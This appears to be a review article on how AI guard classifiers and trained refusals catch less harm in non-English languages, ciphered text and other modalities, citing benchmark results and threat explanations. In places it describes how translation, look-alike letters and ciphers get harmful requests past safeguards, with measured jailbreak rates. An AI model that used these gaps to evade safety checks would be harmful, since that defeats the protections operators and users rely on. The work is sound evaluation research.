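# Language, encoding and modality gaps in AI safety classifiers

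## What a safety classifier reads and how it is tested

An AI safety classifier is a program that sorts text, images or sound into harmful and harmless, so that an AI system can block what its operator does not want it to receive or produce. Companies that run chat assistants use these classifiers to check the inputs and outputs of a language model, the neural network that writes the answers. They also train the language model to refuse harmful requests. Developers built both safeguards mostly on plain English text, but many users write in other languages, and some disguise their text or send a photograph or a recording instead. Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly found that the safeguards catch less of the harm in such inputs. The reason is harder to determine, but it affects how to fix the problem, because a safeguard that cannot process Amharic needs a different repair from one that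 processes Amharic well but still misses a threat.

### Guard classifiers and refusal

A guard classifier is a separate model that reads a prompt (the text a user sends) or an answer and labels it safe or unsafe. Many open guards follow a design from Meta. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a general language model with seven billion adjustable numbers, by continuing its training on a small specialised dataset. Each example contained an instruction to judge either the user's or the assistant's messages, a numbered list of forbidden content categories, the conversation, and a format for the verdict. The model's first word is "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it lists the categories the text violates. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word, so the probability of "unsafe" can serve as a score between 0 and 1.

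The dataset was small, with 13,997 prompts and their responses, which Meta's in-house testers labelled by hand. All the fine-tuning text was English, as was most of the pretraining text, the huge general collection from which Llama 2 first learned language. Inan and colleagues said they could not guarantee adequate performance in other languages.

Newer guards differ from earlier ones mostly in their base model. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark that compares 18 guards, lists NVIDIA's NemotronGuard as built on Llama 3.1, Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard on Qwen3 and OpenAI's GPTSafeGuard on GPT-OSS. *NExT-Guard* (2026) describes Llama Guard 3 and 4 as widely used. Fine-tuning only on English is also no longer standard. A later version of Llama Guard added French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai, according to *ExpGuard* (2026). Some guards now write out their reasoning before giving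 a verdict. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) compared guards that differed only in this step and found that it did not improve accuracy, but noted that current test sets may be too easy to show a benefit.

Refusal is the protected model's own trained behaviour of declining harmful requests, so it needs no second model. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) describes how developers fine-tune a pretrained model on human preferences and AI feedback. After this training, a harmful request makes the opening words of a refusal more likely than those of an answer. Refusal produces no harm score that an operator could log or adjust. To get a number, researchers have to look inside the model, for instance by measuring where a prompt's vector falls along the harmfulness direction, the line from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one.

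### One sentence on its way through

*Hello GPT-4o* (OpenAI, 2024) gives the same harmless greeting in 20 languages. The speaker introduces itself as GPT-4o, a new type of language model, and ends with "it's nice to meet you". Suppose a user pastes the English version into an assistant that has both safeguards.

The greeting arrives as characters. A tokenizer, a fixed program that comes with the model, splits them into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a set list. GPT-4o's list has about 200,000 entries, and the greeting becomes 24 tokens. Each token has a number that identifies one row of a large table the model learned in training. That row is the token's vector. The 24 vectors together are the input representation, and every later step depends on them.

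Inside the guard, layer after layer of the network mixes information between the vectors. At the last position the network computes a raw value *u* for the word "unsafe" and a raw value *v* for the word "safe". If no other word gets any probability worth mentioning, the score is

s = 1 / (1 + e^(v − u)).

For a greeting, *v* should be well above *u*. If the difference is 4, the score is about 0.02. The guard blocks any message that scores above a threshold set by the operator. If the threshold is 0.5, the greeting passes. The protected model then processes the same characters with its own tokenizer and table of vectors. It writes a friendly reply because that is far more probable than a refusal. The operator can also run the guard on the reply before the user sees it.

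An encoder network, rather than the tokenizer's list, converts images and sound into vectors. It cuts an image into patches, or a recording into short slices, and turns each into a vector. These vectors may lie some distance from those of text with the same meaning, a separation called the modality gap. ChatGPT's earlier voice mode transcribed speech before a language model read it. OpenAI later built GPT-4o to take text, images and sound into one network, so a safeguard for text no longer automatically has a transcript to check.

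### How a tokenizer learns its pieces

Most current tokenizers learn their list of tokens by byte-pair encoding. The procedure starts with single characters or bytes, merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a large sample of text into a new token, and repeats until the list reaches its planned size. Churchill and Skiena (2026), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, give the example "she_shakes_shoes". The pair *s* and *h* occurs three times, so *sh* becomes a token. The next two merges create *_sh* and then *es*, which reduces the original sixteen characters to nine tokens.

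Which strings count as frequent depends on the sample. In *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-2's tokenizer had a single token for "rawdownloadcloneembedreportprint", which looks like leftover text from web pages. The same tokenizer split the Arabic word for "why" into separate letters and used six tokens for the four-letter Bulgarian word.

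A word can take more tokens than it has letters because computers store characters as bytes, and a tokenizer that has no token for a whole character encodes its bytes instead. In the common UTF-8 format, an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic or Arabic letter two, and a Chinese character three. One of the words for "you" in Shan, a language of Myanmar, consists of a consonant and three diacritics. Petrov and colleagues found that GPT-4's tokenizer splits it into nine tokens, while the English "you" is a single token.

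Altered English also breaks into shorter tokens. Swapping letters for look-alikes is a surface encoding, meaning that a person can still read the text, but the string no longer matches the pieces that the tokenizer learned from normal spelling. A cipher, which a reader must undo before reading, breaks the text up even more. In *Broken-Token*, Zychlinski and Kainan (2025) enciphered a 613-character passage without changing its length, and the number of tokens that GPT-4o's tokenizer needed rose from 128 to 294.

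OpenAI's greeting shows roughly how large the effect is across languages and how much a better list can reduce it. The ratios are calculated by dividing OpenAI's counts.

| Language | Tokens, earlier tokenizer | Ratio to English | Tokens, GPT-4o tokenizer | Ratio to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 27 | 1.0 | 24 | 1.0 |
| French | 31 | 1.1 | 28 | 1.2 |
| Russian | 39 | 1.4 | 23 | 1.0 |
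| Arabic | 53 | 2.0 | 26 | 1.1 |
| Hindi | 90 | 3.3 | 31 | 1.3 |
| Gujarati | 145 | 5.4 | 33 | 1.4 |
| Telugu | 159 | 5.9 | 45 | 1.9 |

OpenAI's comparison is a small sample because it used one greeting, in 20 languages that OpenAI chose itself. Petrov and colleagues had used FLORES-200, a collection of about 2,000 sentences that human translators put into 200 languages. On the tokenizer of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the same content took 1.6 times as many tokens in Italian as in English, 3 times as many in Arabic, 11.7 in Burmese and 15 in Shan. Those figures are now out of date. On GPT-4o's tokenizer, Churchill and Skiena found that the ratio to English had fallen from 8.44 to 1.96 for Telugu but was still 8.1 for Shan.

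In the most recent broad count, *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) ran 11 tokenizers over FLORES sentences and found that every African language tested took more tokens than English on all of them. The script matters more than the language. On the tokenizer that Somide lists for GPT-5, Bambara written in Latin letters takes 1.98 times as many tokens as English, while Bambara written in N'Ko, a West African alphabet, takes 8.92 times as many. The choice of tokenizer can matter as much. Amharic, written in the Ethiopic script, takes 7.36 times as many tokens as English on the GPT-5 tokenizer but 2.47 times as many on Google's Gemma 4 tokenizer. N'Ko stays near 9 times the English count on both.

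Somide's ratios compare tokens per word, so they don't account for differences in how many words languages use to say the same sentence. Churchill and Skiena compare tokens per sentence and get a ratio of 5.91 for Amharic on the GPT-4o tokenizer, while Somide gets 7.36 on effectively the same token list. An Amharic translation that used about a fifth fewer words than the English would account for the difference.

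For safety, the tokenizers of guard models matter most, and a fine-tuned guard normally keeps its base model's tokenizer. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) reports the average number of tokens per word over 11 languages in Indian scripts: 2.70 for Gemma 3, 9.36 for Qwen3 and 10.43 for Llama 3.1. YuFeng-XGuard is built on Qwen3, and NemotronGuard on Llama 3.1. Nepali takes only 3.76 tokens per word on Llama 3, according to *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026), so other scripts must need many more. A guard built on Llama 3.1 still splits many Indian-language prompts into long strings of fragments.

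A better token list can lower these counts. *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026) describes a list of about 262,000 tokens that needs fewer tokens than GPT-4o's in 172 of 204 languages. Feeding the model raw bytes instead of tokens does not remove the differences between languages. Petrov and colleagues found that Shan text takes 3.94 times as many bytes as English, because each Shan consonant and diacritic takes three bytes.

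### What the fragments do to the vectors

A common English word has its own vector, which training has adjusted over many occurrences. When the tokenizer splits a character into bytes, the model instead gets two or three byte vectors, each shared with many unrelated characters. Its early layers have to combine these vectors to identify the character, and then the word. The model can learn to do this if pretraining included plenty of that script. Otherwise, its later layers and the safeguard work from a poor representation.

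Churchill and Skiena offer some evidence that models can handle characters split into several tokens. For 12 low-resource languages, meaning languages with little text available for training, they gave the small model Llama 3.2 1B single tokens for characters it had previously read in pieces. They kept the model frozen and derived the new tokens' vectors from its existing ones. The model's last internal state for a sentence was often similar before and after the change, so it had apparently been combining the pieces into something like one unit. The method assumes that pretraining included the language, and the model may still fail to combine the pieces in some cases.

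*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) argues that, other things equal, a model gives lower probability to a string that its tokenizer splits into more pieces, and that this may hurt performance in low-resource languages. Somide looked for this effect in GPT-4o's results on three standard tests in 15 African languages and found no relation between token ratio and accuracy (a correlation of 0.039). Amharic has a much higher token ratio than Wolof (7.36 versus 1.52) but also a higher average accuracy (59% versus 37%). Somide attributes accuracy to the amount of training text, regardless of how the tokenizer splits it.

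That seems right for Wolof, but the study is a weak test of heavy fragmentation because 14 of its 15 languages lie between 1.35 and 2.26, and only Amharic is higher. It also measured general knowledge and reasoning, so a guard's score may not behave the same way. For now, a high token count is best read as a sign that a language has been neglected, not as proof that a model cannot understand it.

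A model can also take in only a limited number of tokens at once. By Somide's count, a window that holds about 105,000 English words holds fewer than 12,000 words in N'Ko.

### Thresholds and test scores

Developers choose a classifier's threshold using examples they already have. The Bangla guard in *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) refuses a prompt when the probability of "unsafe" is at least 0.43. Below that, it marks the prompt for review if the most probable label has a probability of 0.55 or less, and otherwise lets it through. The developers chose these values using 348 examples to balance missed harm against false alarms. They also provide a lower threshold of 0.35 for operators who want to catch more harmful prompts.

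*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) compares two ways to set a guard's threshold. The first maximizes the sum of the share of harmful prompts caught and the share of harmless prompts passed. The second uses the lowest score that any known harmful example received, so that the guard misses none of those examples. However, a harmful prompt in a language missing from the examples may well score below that threshold.

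Developers sometimes set several thresholds. *PGuard* (2026) describes a guard that scores text token by token as it comes in. It uses separate thresholds for prompts and answers, and for plain text and text with images, so a score of 0.4 can be flagged for one kind of input and not for another.

Suppose a researcher tests a guard on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts in English, then on translations of all 200 into another language. The guard blocks 90 harmful and 10 harmless prompts in English, and 40 harmful and 5 harmless prompts in the other language.

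| | English | Other language |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate (share of harmful prompts blocked; also "recall") | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| False-positive rate (share of harmless prompts blocked) | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Precision (share of blocked prompts that were harmful) | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

F1 is twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum. Here it falls from 0.90 to 0.55. Precision barely changes, so an operator who reviewed only the blocked prompts would not notice the problem.

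F1 also depends on the ratio of harmful to harmless prompts. If there were 10,000 harmless prompts and the guard's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, false alarms would far outnumber correct detections, and F1 would be 0.15 in English and 0.13 in the other language. The gap in F1 would almost disappear, even though the guard would still miss 60 of every 100 harmful prompts in the other language.

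Results from different test sets are hard to compare, partly because each set defines harm in its own way. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) lists F1 scores of 0.12, 0.38 and 0.61 for OpenAI's moderation service on three sets. Comparing a classifier's performance across languages therefore requires testing it on the same prompts in each language, ideally with checked translations.

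The counts in the example don't show why the guard did worse in the other language. It may rank prompts in that language as well as it does in English but give them all lower scores. A lower threshold for that language would then bring the rates back to 90 and 10. Or the guard may be worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, in which case a lower threshold would catch more harmful prompts only by blocking many more harmless ones.

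AUROC distinguishes these cases. It is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. It does not depend on a threshold, so subtracting the same amount from every score leaves it unchanged, while F1 can fall sharply. An operator who can tolerate very few false alarms may care more about recall at a strict false-positive rate, which Na also reports, because a classifier with a good AUROC can still have low recall at that rate.

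A model's refusal doesn't come with a score that researchers can use to rank prompts, so they usually count outcomes. The unsafe-response rate is the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer. Many papers call it the attack success rate or jailbreak success rate. In the example, 60 of the 100 harmful prompts in the other language get past the guard. If the model behind it refuses 40 of them, gives confused replies to 8 and gives harmful answers to 12, the unsafe-response rate of the whole system is 12%.

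Wei and colleagues put replies that missed the point into a third class, "unclear", and did not grade the on-topic answers for accuracy. A model that understands a language poorly can therefore have a low unsafe-response rate simply because it fails to help anyone.

### Mismatched generalization and two hypotheses

Wei and colleagues gave two reasons why models still answered some harmful requests after extensive safety training. The first is competing objectives: developers also train a model to follow instructions and continue text fluently, and a request can bring that training into conflict with the training to refuse. The second, which they named mismatched generalization, is that pretraining covers more text, and more varied text, than safety training does, so a model picks up abilities that its safety training didn't cover. When a harmful request arrives in a form that the model can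 read but that its safety training left out, the model may answer it.

Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3 on 32 harmful prompts from the developers' safety tests and on 317 others. Attacks based on the two explanations got answers to over 96% of the prompts, including all 32 from the developers. That figure doesn't separate the two causes, and the models are now more than three years old. Wei and colleagues also had no access to the models' safety data, and wrote only that it "likely" lacked the unusual inputs used in the attacks. Their lasting contribution was to question how far safety training extends beyond the data it uses. Developers had claimed that it carries over from one language to another, and Wei and colleagues advised caution about expecting it to reach far. They also argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning that a safeguard should be as sophisticated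 as the model it protects. Otherwise, larger models might make the mismatch worse by learning to read more kinds of input while the safety data stay narrow.

Guard classifiers can suffer from the same mismatch if they lack safety examples in a language, but they may also not understand the language at all. The original Llama Guard was vulnerable to both problems because its pretraining was mostly in English and its fine-tuning was in English.

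Two hypotheses about what safeguards learn lead to different predictions. The concept hypothesis holds that training gives a safeguard a general concept of harm, which it can apply to any input it understands. Its performance should then drop slightly in Spanish and more in a language that the underlying model barely understands. These drops should shrink as models learn more languages, even if nobody adds safety data. The coverage hypothesis holds that a safeguard learns harm as it appears in its training data, so its performance depends on the range of languages, formats and media in that data. Performance should then drop even on some inputs that the model understands perfectly well. Adding Thai examples should improve performance in Thai but do little for speech.

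*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) uses a five-point scale to rate how obviously harmful an English prompt looks from its wording alone. If guards rely on telltale English words, translation should reduce detection most for the most obvious prompts, because it removes those words. If guards instead have a general concept of harm, the obvious prompts should be the easiest to detect in any language they can process.

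The truth may well lie between the two hypotheses, and it may differ between guards and refusal. High accuracy on English test prompts cannot distinguish the hypotheses, because both predict it. Failure in a language the model hardly understands cannot distinguish them either. Tests can distinguish them only with inputs that safety training left out but that the model demonstrably understands, because it can translate them or answer harmless questions in the same form.

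## Guard classifiers tested across languages

Most guards do worse on content translated from English than on the English original, but the size of the drop varies widely. On one set of prompts, one guard loses four points of F1 in Arabic and another loses 74 (the studies report F1 on a scale from 0 to 100). Part of the variation comes from the test sets, which differ in what they count as harm and in who wrote them.

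### Languages claimed and languages tested

In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen Team claims that its guard supports 119 languages and dialects, but 13 languages account for 94% of the 1.19 million safety training examples, and Chinese and English alone for almost half. The team tested the guard on prompts in 40 languages and published separate scores for ten of them, with one average for the other 30. About two thirds of the claimed languages therefore have no score. For those languages, the claim relies on the base model, Qwen3, being able to read them and on what the guard learned about harm in a few languages carrying over to the rest, which in effect assumes the concept hypothesis.

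Other developers leave wider gaps between the languages a guard is meant to cover and those it was trained or tested on. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reports that DuoGuard's developers claim it supports 29 languages but tested it on four. *CREST* (2025) describes a guard trained on 13 languages and meant for 100.

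The Qwen Team also ran other companies' guards on its test prompts, which come from RTP-LX, a set of toxic prompts that paid professionals adapted to each language.

| Guard (F1 on prompts) | English | Chinese | Arabic | Average of 30 other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0 | 47.4 | 46.6 | 46.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 37.6 | 35.1 | 44.4 | 42.7 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 95.4 | 77.4 | 21.1 | 35.7 |
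| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 92.1 | 90.6 | 88.4 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 74.8 | 62.4 | 43.5 | 43.9 |

NVIDIA's Nemotron guard has the best English score in the table and the worst Arabic one. Llama Guard 4 does slightly better outside English, but only because it scores poorly in every language, so a small gap between languages doesn't prove that a guard is good. Its scores are probably low because RTP-LX counts abusive language as harmful, while Meta's categories mostly cover crimes and dangerous requests.

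The two Qwen3Guard rows show the same model in strict and loose modes. Strict mode treats the model's middle label, "controversial", as unsafe, while loose mode treats it as safe. Loose mode therefore can't add false alarms, and any drop in F1 comes from missed harm. Switching from strict to loose mode lowers F1 by 17 points in English and 45 in Arabic. Much of the harm in Arabic must therefore get the middle label, which is consistent with the guard still detecting the harm but scoring it lower. An operator who chose loose mode after testing in English would miss far more harm in Arabic than they would expect from the English results.

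Guards' scores fell less across languages on answers than on prompts. On a set of answers in 17 languages from the developers of PolyGuard, another multilingual guard, the Nemotron guard scored 76.9 in English and 63.6 in Arabic. Answers may give a guard more text to judge than prompts do. The origin of the text also differs. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes PolyGuard's test data as translated from English, which may make it easier for an English-trained guard than text adapted by professionals. The Qwen Team's results don't show which of these matters more.

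### Missed harm and false alarms

Few developers of hosted moderation services appear in such tables, so outside tests matter more for these services. Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Localization*, tested five hosted services and eight open guards on 1,341 messages in Singlish, an English-based creole spoken in Singapore, and on translations into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. They used default settings, with a threshold of 0.5 for guards that gave a probability. Averaged over the four languages, F1 was 69.5 for Google Cloud Model Armor, 66.2 for Azure AI Content Safety, 51.1 for OpenAI's moderation service, 28.4 for Perspective API and 21.5 for AWS Bedrock Guardrails. Scores also varied by language, and one service scored 66.5 on Singlish but less than 1 on both Chinese and Tamil.

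About 77% of the test messages are harmful, so a program that flagged every message would have a precision of 77%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of 87. A guard that scores below 87 must have missed some harmful messages, and one that scores near zero missed almost all of them. WildGuard, an open guard that its developers evaluated only in English, scored 78.9 on Singlish and 2.3 on Tamil. It caught between 1% and 2% of the harmful Tamil messages.

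Higher scores are harder to interpret. Llama Guard 4 scored higher on Tamil (73.8) than on Singlish (60.5). It may have recognised more of the harm in Tamil, or it may have flagged more Tamil messages of every kind, which would also raise its score on this test. The ranking of the guards also needs some caution, because Chua and colleagues created 22% of the messages by searching for Singlish text that five particular guards misclassified. This made the test harder for those five, which included the AWS, Azure and OpenAI services and Llama Guard 3.

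The guards also raised false alarms on Singlish. One common expression of frustration mentions jumping onto the metro tracks. Human annotators recognised it as exaggeration, but most guards flagged it as self-harm.

Few test sets would detect such errors. Of the 27 safety benchmarks that Mustafa and Wu reviewed, only five measure false alarms systematically and seven ignore them. RTP-LX is one of the five. In its developers' tests, Gemma 2B, a small general model, labelled up to 40% of harmless texts toxic, while Llama Guard raised almost no false alarms. If later versions of Llama Guard behave the same way, their low scores on RTP-LX come almost entirely from failing to flag harmful texts.

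Researchers also use guards to judge whether another model's answer was harmful. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) compares two such judges with human annotators, who read Korean translations of the answers. Qwen's guard agreed with the humans on all 50 cases in Korean, 86% in Bengali and Telugu, and 70% in Swahili. A guard built on Gemma fell from 88% in Korean to 64% in Swahili. With only 50 cases per language, these rates are rough estimates, and they don't show whether the judges missed harmful answers or flagged harmless ones. Even so, a researcher who uses such a judge to count harmful Swahili answers could get a very inaccurate count.

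### Ten African languages

Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026), in *UbuntuGuard*, tested guards in African languages, using rules that reflect local circumstances. They started from questions that health workers, teachers, lawyers, religious leaders and other professionals had written for a Google project to expose weaknesses in AI systems. The project involved 155 experts in Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, South Africa and Uganda.

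For each question, GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for how an assistant should answer it in that country. For example, when asked whether becoming a pastor in Nigeria is a good career, the assistant must not present the job as a quick way to get rich, and must warn about schemes that offer instant ordination. Two other language models then wrote short dialogues in which the assistant either follows the rules or breaks at least one, and the guard has to tell the two kinds apart.

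The rules and dialogues were translated with Google Translate into Akan, Ewe, Hausa, Igbo, Luganda, Nyanja, Swahili, Tumbuka, Xhosa, Yoruba and Zulu. An automatic quality check then removed 35% of the translated test pairs, including all the Tumbuka ones, and left 2,307. Native speakers of four of the languages read 20 pairs each to set the cut-off for this check.

The study covers eight guards and seven general language models. The table gives all the guards and three of the general models.

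| Model (F1) | All in English | Dialogue translated, rules in English | Both translated | Change, all English to both translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Guards with fixed categories* | | | | |
| NeMoGuard 8B | 36.94 | 1.77 | 1.41 | −36 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.22 | 44.50 | 37.61 | −13 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.31 | 60.53 | 60.90 | +3 |
| CultureGuard 8B | 86.76 | 69.91 | 67.00 | −20 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 63.70 | 30.32 | 41.84 | −22 |
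| *Guards that accept new rules* | | | | |
| DynaGuard 8B | 82.06 | 67.79 | 75.37 | −7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.26 | 84.85 | 78.27 | −19 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.11 | 81.48 | 51.96 | −43 |
| *General models* | | | | |
| Qwen 32B | 98.56 | 80.87 | 73.31 | −25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.51 | 87.62 | 76.50 | −22 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 98.42 | 83.14 | 80.59 | −18 |

When the test is in English, Qwen 32B scores highest overall, at 98.56, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard 20B scores highest among the guard models, at 97.26. When both the rules and the dialogue are in an African language, their scores fall to 73.31 and 78.27, respectively.

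Most guards with fixed categories score much lower, even in English. They were trained to detect categories such as crime and hate, which don't cover bad career advice. Their English scores therefore reflect unfamiliar rules more than language.

If about half of the dialogues break a rule, as their construction suggests, a program that flagged everything would have an F1 score of about 67. With everything translated, five of the eight guards score below that and CultureGuard only matches it. NeMoGuard, the study's name for the Nemotron guard, catches fewer than 1% of the violations. Abdullahi and colleagues found that CultureGuard misses fewer violations in the African languages than in English, yet its F1 drops by 20 points after translation. It must therefore be raising more false alarms in the African languages.

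Swahili was the easiest of the African languages. When everything was translated, a selection of the models misjudged 24% of the dialogues in Swahili, 32% in Zulu, 42% in Luganda and 44% in Nyanja. The last two figures are uncertain because only 74 Luganda and 39 Nyanja pairs passed the quality check.

The general models had no guard training, yet Qwen 32B loses 25 points and DeepSeek 18, about as much as the 19 that gpt-oss-safeguard 20B loses. Narrow guard training therefore can't explain the general models' losses. Weak comprehension of the languages probably accounts for much of them, and flawed translations for some. But nobody checked whether the models understood the dialogues, so the test can't show how a guard would perform in a language it reads well but was given no safety examples in.

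### The language of the policy

An operator who serves Hausa speakers may want to write the guard's rules in Hausa too. Abdullahi and colleagues ran two tests on the same translated dialogues, changing only the language of the rules. They did not test English dialogues with translated rules. Translating the rules lowered the scores of 11 of the 15 models. The largest drop was from 81.48 to 51.96, for gpt-oss-safeguard 120B, while DynaGuard gained almost eight points.

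Abdullahi and colleagues suggest that safety training made the 120B guard too dependent on English patterns of harm, since the general model it comes from scores 64.61 when everything is translated. But when only the rules stay in English, the guard scores slightly higher than the general model (81.48 to 80.25). It handles the translated dialogues well enough, so it seems to have trouble applying translated rules.

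Mozilla.ai ran a smaller test in Farsi and English, described in *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*. Its testers wrote 30 questions that asylum seekers, or the officials who interview them, might ask a chatbot, and prepared a checked Farsi version of each. Three language models answered all 60 questions. Three guards then judged every answer twice, once against a policy in English and once against the same policy in Farsi. Among other things, the policy required answers to take account of detention risks and acknowledge that procedures vary by region.

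Two of the guards, FlowJudge and Glider, give scores on five-point scales, and the testers counted a difference of two points or more as a discrepancy. Changing the policy's language shifted FlowJudge's score by that much for 3 of 180 answers and Glider's for 78. The third guard, GPT-5-nano, is a small general model that gave yes-or-no verdicts, and it reversed about 27 of the 180.

FlowJudge's consistency is less impressive because it gave almost everything high marks. One of the authors, a fluent Farsi speaker, rated Mistral Small's answers at 4.10 out of 5 in English and 3.55 in Farsi. Under the English policy, FlowJudge rated them at 4.20 and 4.65, so it missed the decline in Farsi. GPT-5-nano was too strict. It rejected 11 of Mistral Small's 30 English answers under the English policy and 3 under the Farsi policy, while the human rater rejected none. Glider was stricter than the human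 throughout. It sometimes justified its scores with names that didn't appear in the answer, and the testers saw this more often when the policy or the answer was in Farsi.

The language of the policy can change the verdict, but these numbers probably overstate how often, because a guard may also change its verdict when it judges the same answer twice under the same policy. FlowJudge and Glider ran only once, and the testers don't report how often such changes occur. An English policy isn't always better, either. It brought Glider closer to the human scores, but GPT-5-nano was closer with the Farsi policy when it judged Mistral Small's answers.

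### Translated and native test sets

Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 test collections from 2019 to 2026, 27 on safety and ten on general language ability. Eight contain only native-language text, two contain only text translated from English, and two contain only synthetic text. The other 25 mix these sources. Translation from English is the main method, even in collections that their developers present as multilingual.

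The reviewers rated each collection from 0 to 2 on nine qualities. The safety collections averaged 0.44 for coverage of dialects and mixed languages and 0.81 for harm categories drawn from local life. Only seven of the 27 safety collections focus on low-resource languages, compared with nine of the ten ability tests. The ratings are rough. When the second author rescored 12 collections without seeing the first scores, the two sets of scores matched exactly in 51% of cases.

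Translation can change the harm that a test is supposed to measure. SafetyBench, one test collection, reports that ChatGPT refused to translate some unsafe text and altered other passages. LinguaSafe, another collection, reports an error rate of 71% in Bengali before steps were added to refine the translations. Such mistakes also distort comparisons between languages.

Even if the translation is flawless, a test translated from English contains only harms that someone first expressed in English. It will not include an insult that exists only in Hausa. Suppose 70% of the harmful messages in some language have English counterparts, and a guard catches 80% of those and 10% of the rest. A translated test will give a detection rate of 80%, but the true rate is 59%, and adding more translated items won't reveal the difference. For the same reason, a test translated from standard English would never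 have turned up the false alarms over the Singlish metro expression.

The same gap affects tests that look independent. *HaloGuard 1.0* tests its guard on PolyGuard's test set because that set came from different English sources and a different translation process than its own data. This is a fair check against memorised examples, but both datasets were translated from English, so neither can contain a harm that has no English version.

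Some harms depend on the situation more than the wording. Mozilla.ai's testers point out that telling a political asylum seeker to contact their home country's embassy may expose them to arrest, though the advice wouldn't violate a general safety policy. IndoSafety, a collection for Indonesia, lists seven local categories missing from Llama Guard's, including regional separatism and distortions of Pancasila, the country's founding philosophy. Local categories make a test more relevant, but someone has to decide whose categories to use. Not everyone would call these harms, since a rule against separatist speech protects the government at least as much as the public.

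People who know the local risks supplied the topics for Abdullahi and colleagues' test, but its sentences were translated from English. It therefore covers local harms but not the way local speakers would phrase them.

Writing tests in the language itself is slow and expensive. More than 20 institutions worked on AfriHate, a collection of about 75,000 items in 15 African languages. Tests written by native speakers can also be unbalanced. About two thirds of the contributors to AraSafe, an Arabic collection, came from Egypt. Careful local work can still produce good results. In a series of hate-speech competitions that Mustafa and Wu describe, the best classifier for Bodo, a low-resource language of India, reached an F1 of 85, while the best for English reached 81. Annotators agreed more often on the Bodo texts, which were also easier on average, so the result reflects the data as much as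 the classifiers.

For *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to extract rules from 17 regulatory sources in their original languages. Language models then wrote test items directly in 13 language settings, with separate sets for French and Canadian French. These items can refer to local laws and institutions, but a language model's Turkish, for example, may differ from how people in Turkey write. Native speakers who checked a sample agreed with 81.6% of the labels. The 13 settings include none of the ten African languages that Abdullahi and colleagues tested.

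## Refusals tested across languages

GPT-4 and ChatGPT refused nearly every harmful request in English but answered many of the same requests in low-resource languages. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023) found that GPT-4's unsafe-response rate rose from under 1% to 79%. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023) found that ChatGPT's rose from under 1% to an average of 10% over nine other languages.

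Results from 2026 are more mixed. Many models still refuse less reliably in other languages than in English, but some do worst in English, and estimates of the gap vary widely. Refusal is harder to measure than a guard's verdict because someone has to judge whether each answer is harmful, and the answers are often in a language the researchers don't know.

### A joint test by government institutes

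AI institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom ran a joint test and published it in January 2026 in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). They tested two open-weight models from 2024, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in English and nine other languages: Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili and Telugu.

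The full English set had 699 prompts, some of them harmless, on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, nonviolent crime and attempts to override a model's instructions. The institutes produced over 6,000 translated prompts, partly by machine, and native speakers checked them. Annotators at the institutes marked an answer as acceptable only if it was both safe and relevant, so subtracting the acceptability rate from 100% does not give the unsafe-response rate.

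One model averaged 85.1% acceptable answers and the other 73.7%, but the published results don't show which was which. In every language, each model's results were within about 10 to 15% of its English results. Results in Mandarin and Japanese were also worse than in English, so the gap was not confined to languages with little training text.

Differences between types of harm are larger than the averages show. The models did worst on attempts to override instructions, and in Japanese, Korean and Swahili at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time. English did worse than other languages on privacy, with an acceptability rate about 8% below that of the best language for one model and about 14% below for the other. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points on the same type of harm.

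The Canadian institute, which handled Cantonese, found that a model often answered the same request differently in English and Cantonese. The model was as likely to give an acceptable answer only in English as only in Cantonese, so neither language was safer overall.

### Ten models in 79 languages

*Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages and found much higher failure rates. Its "bypass rate" is the percentage of requests answered safely in English that the same model answered unsafely in translation. Average bypass rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%.

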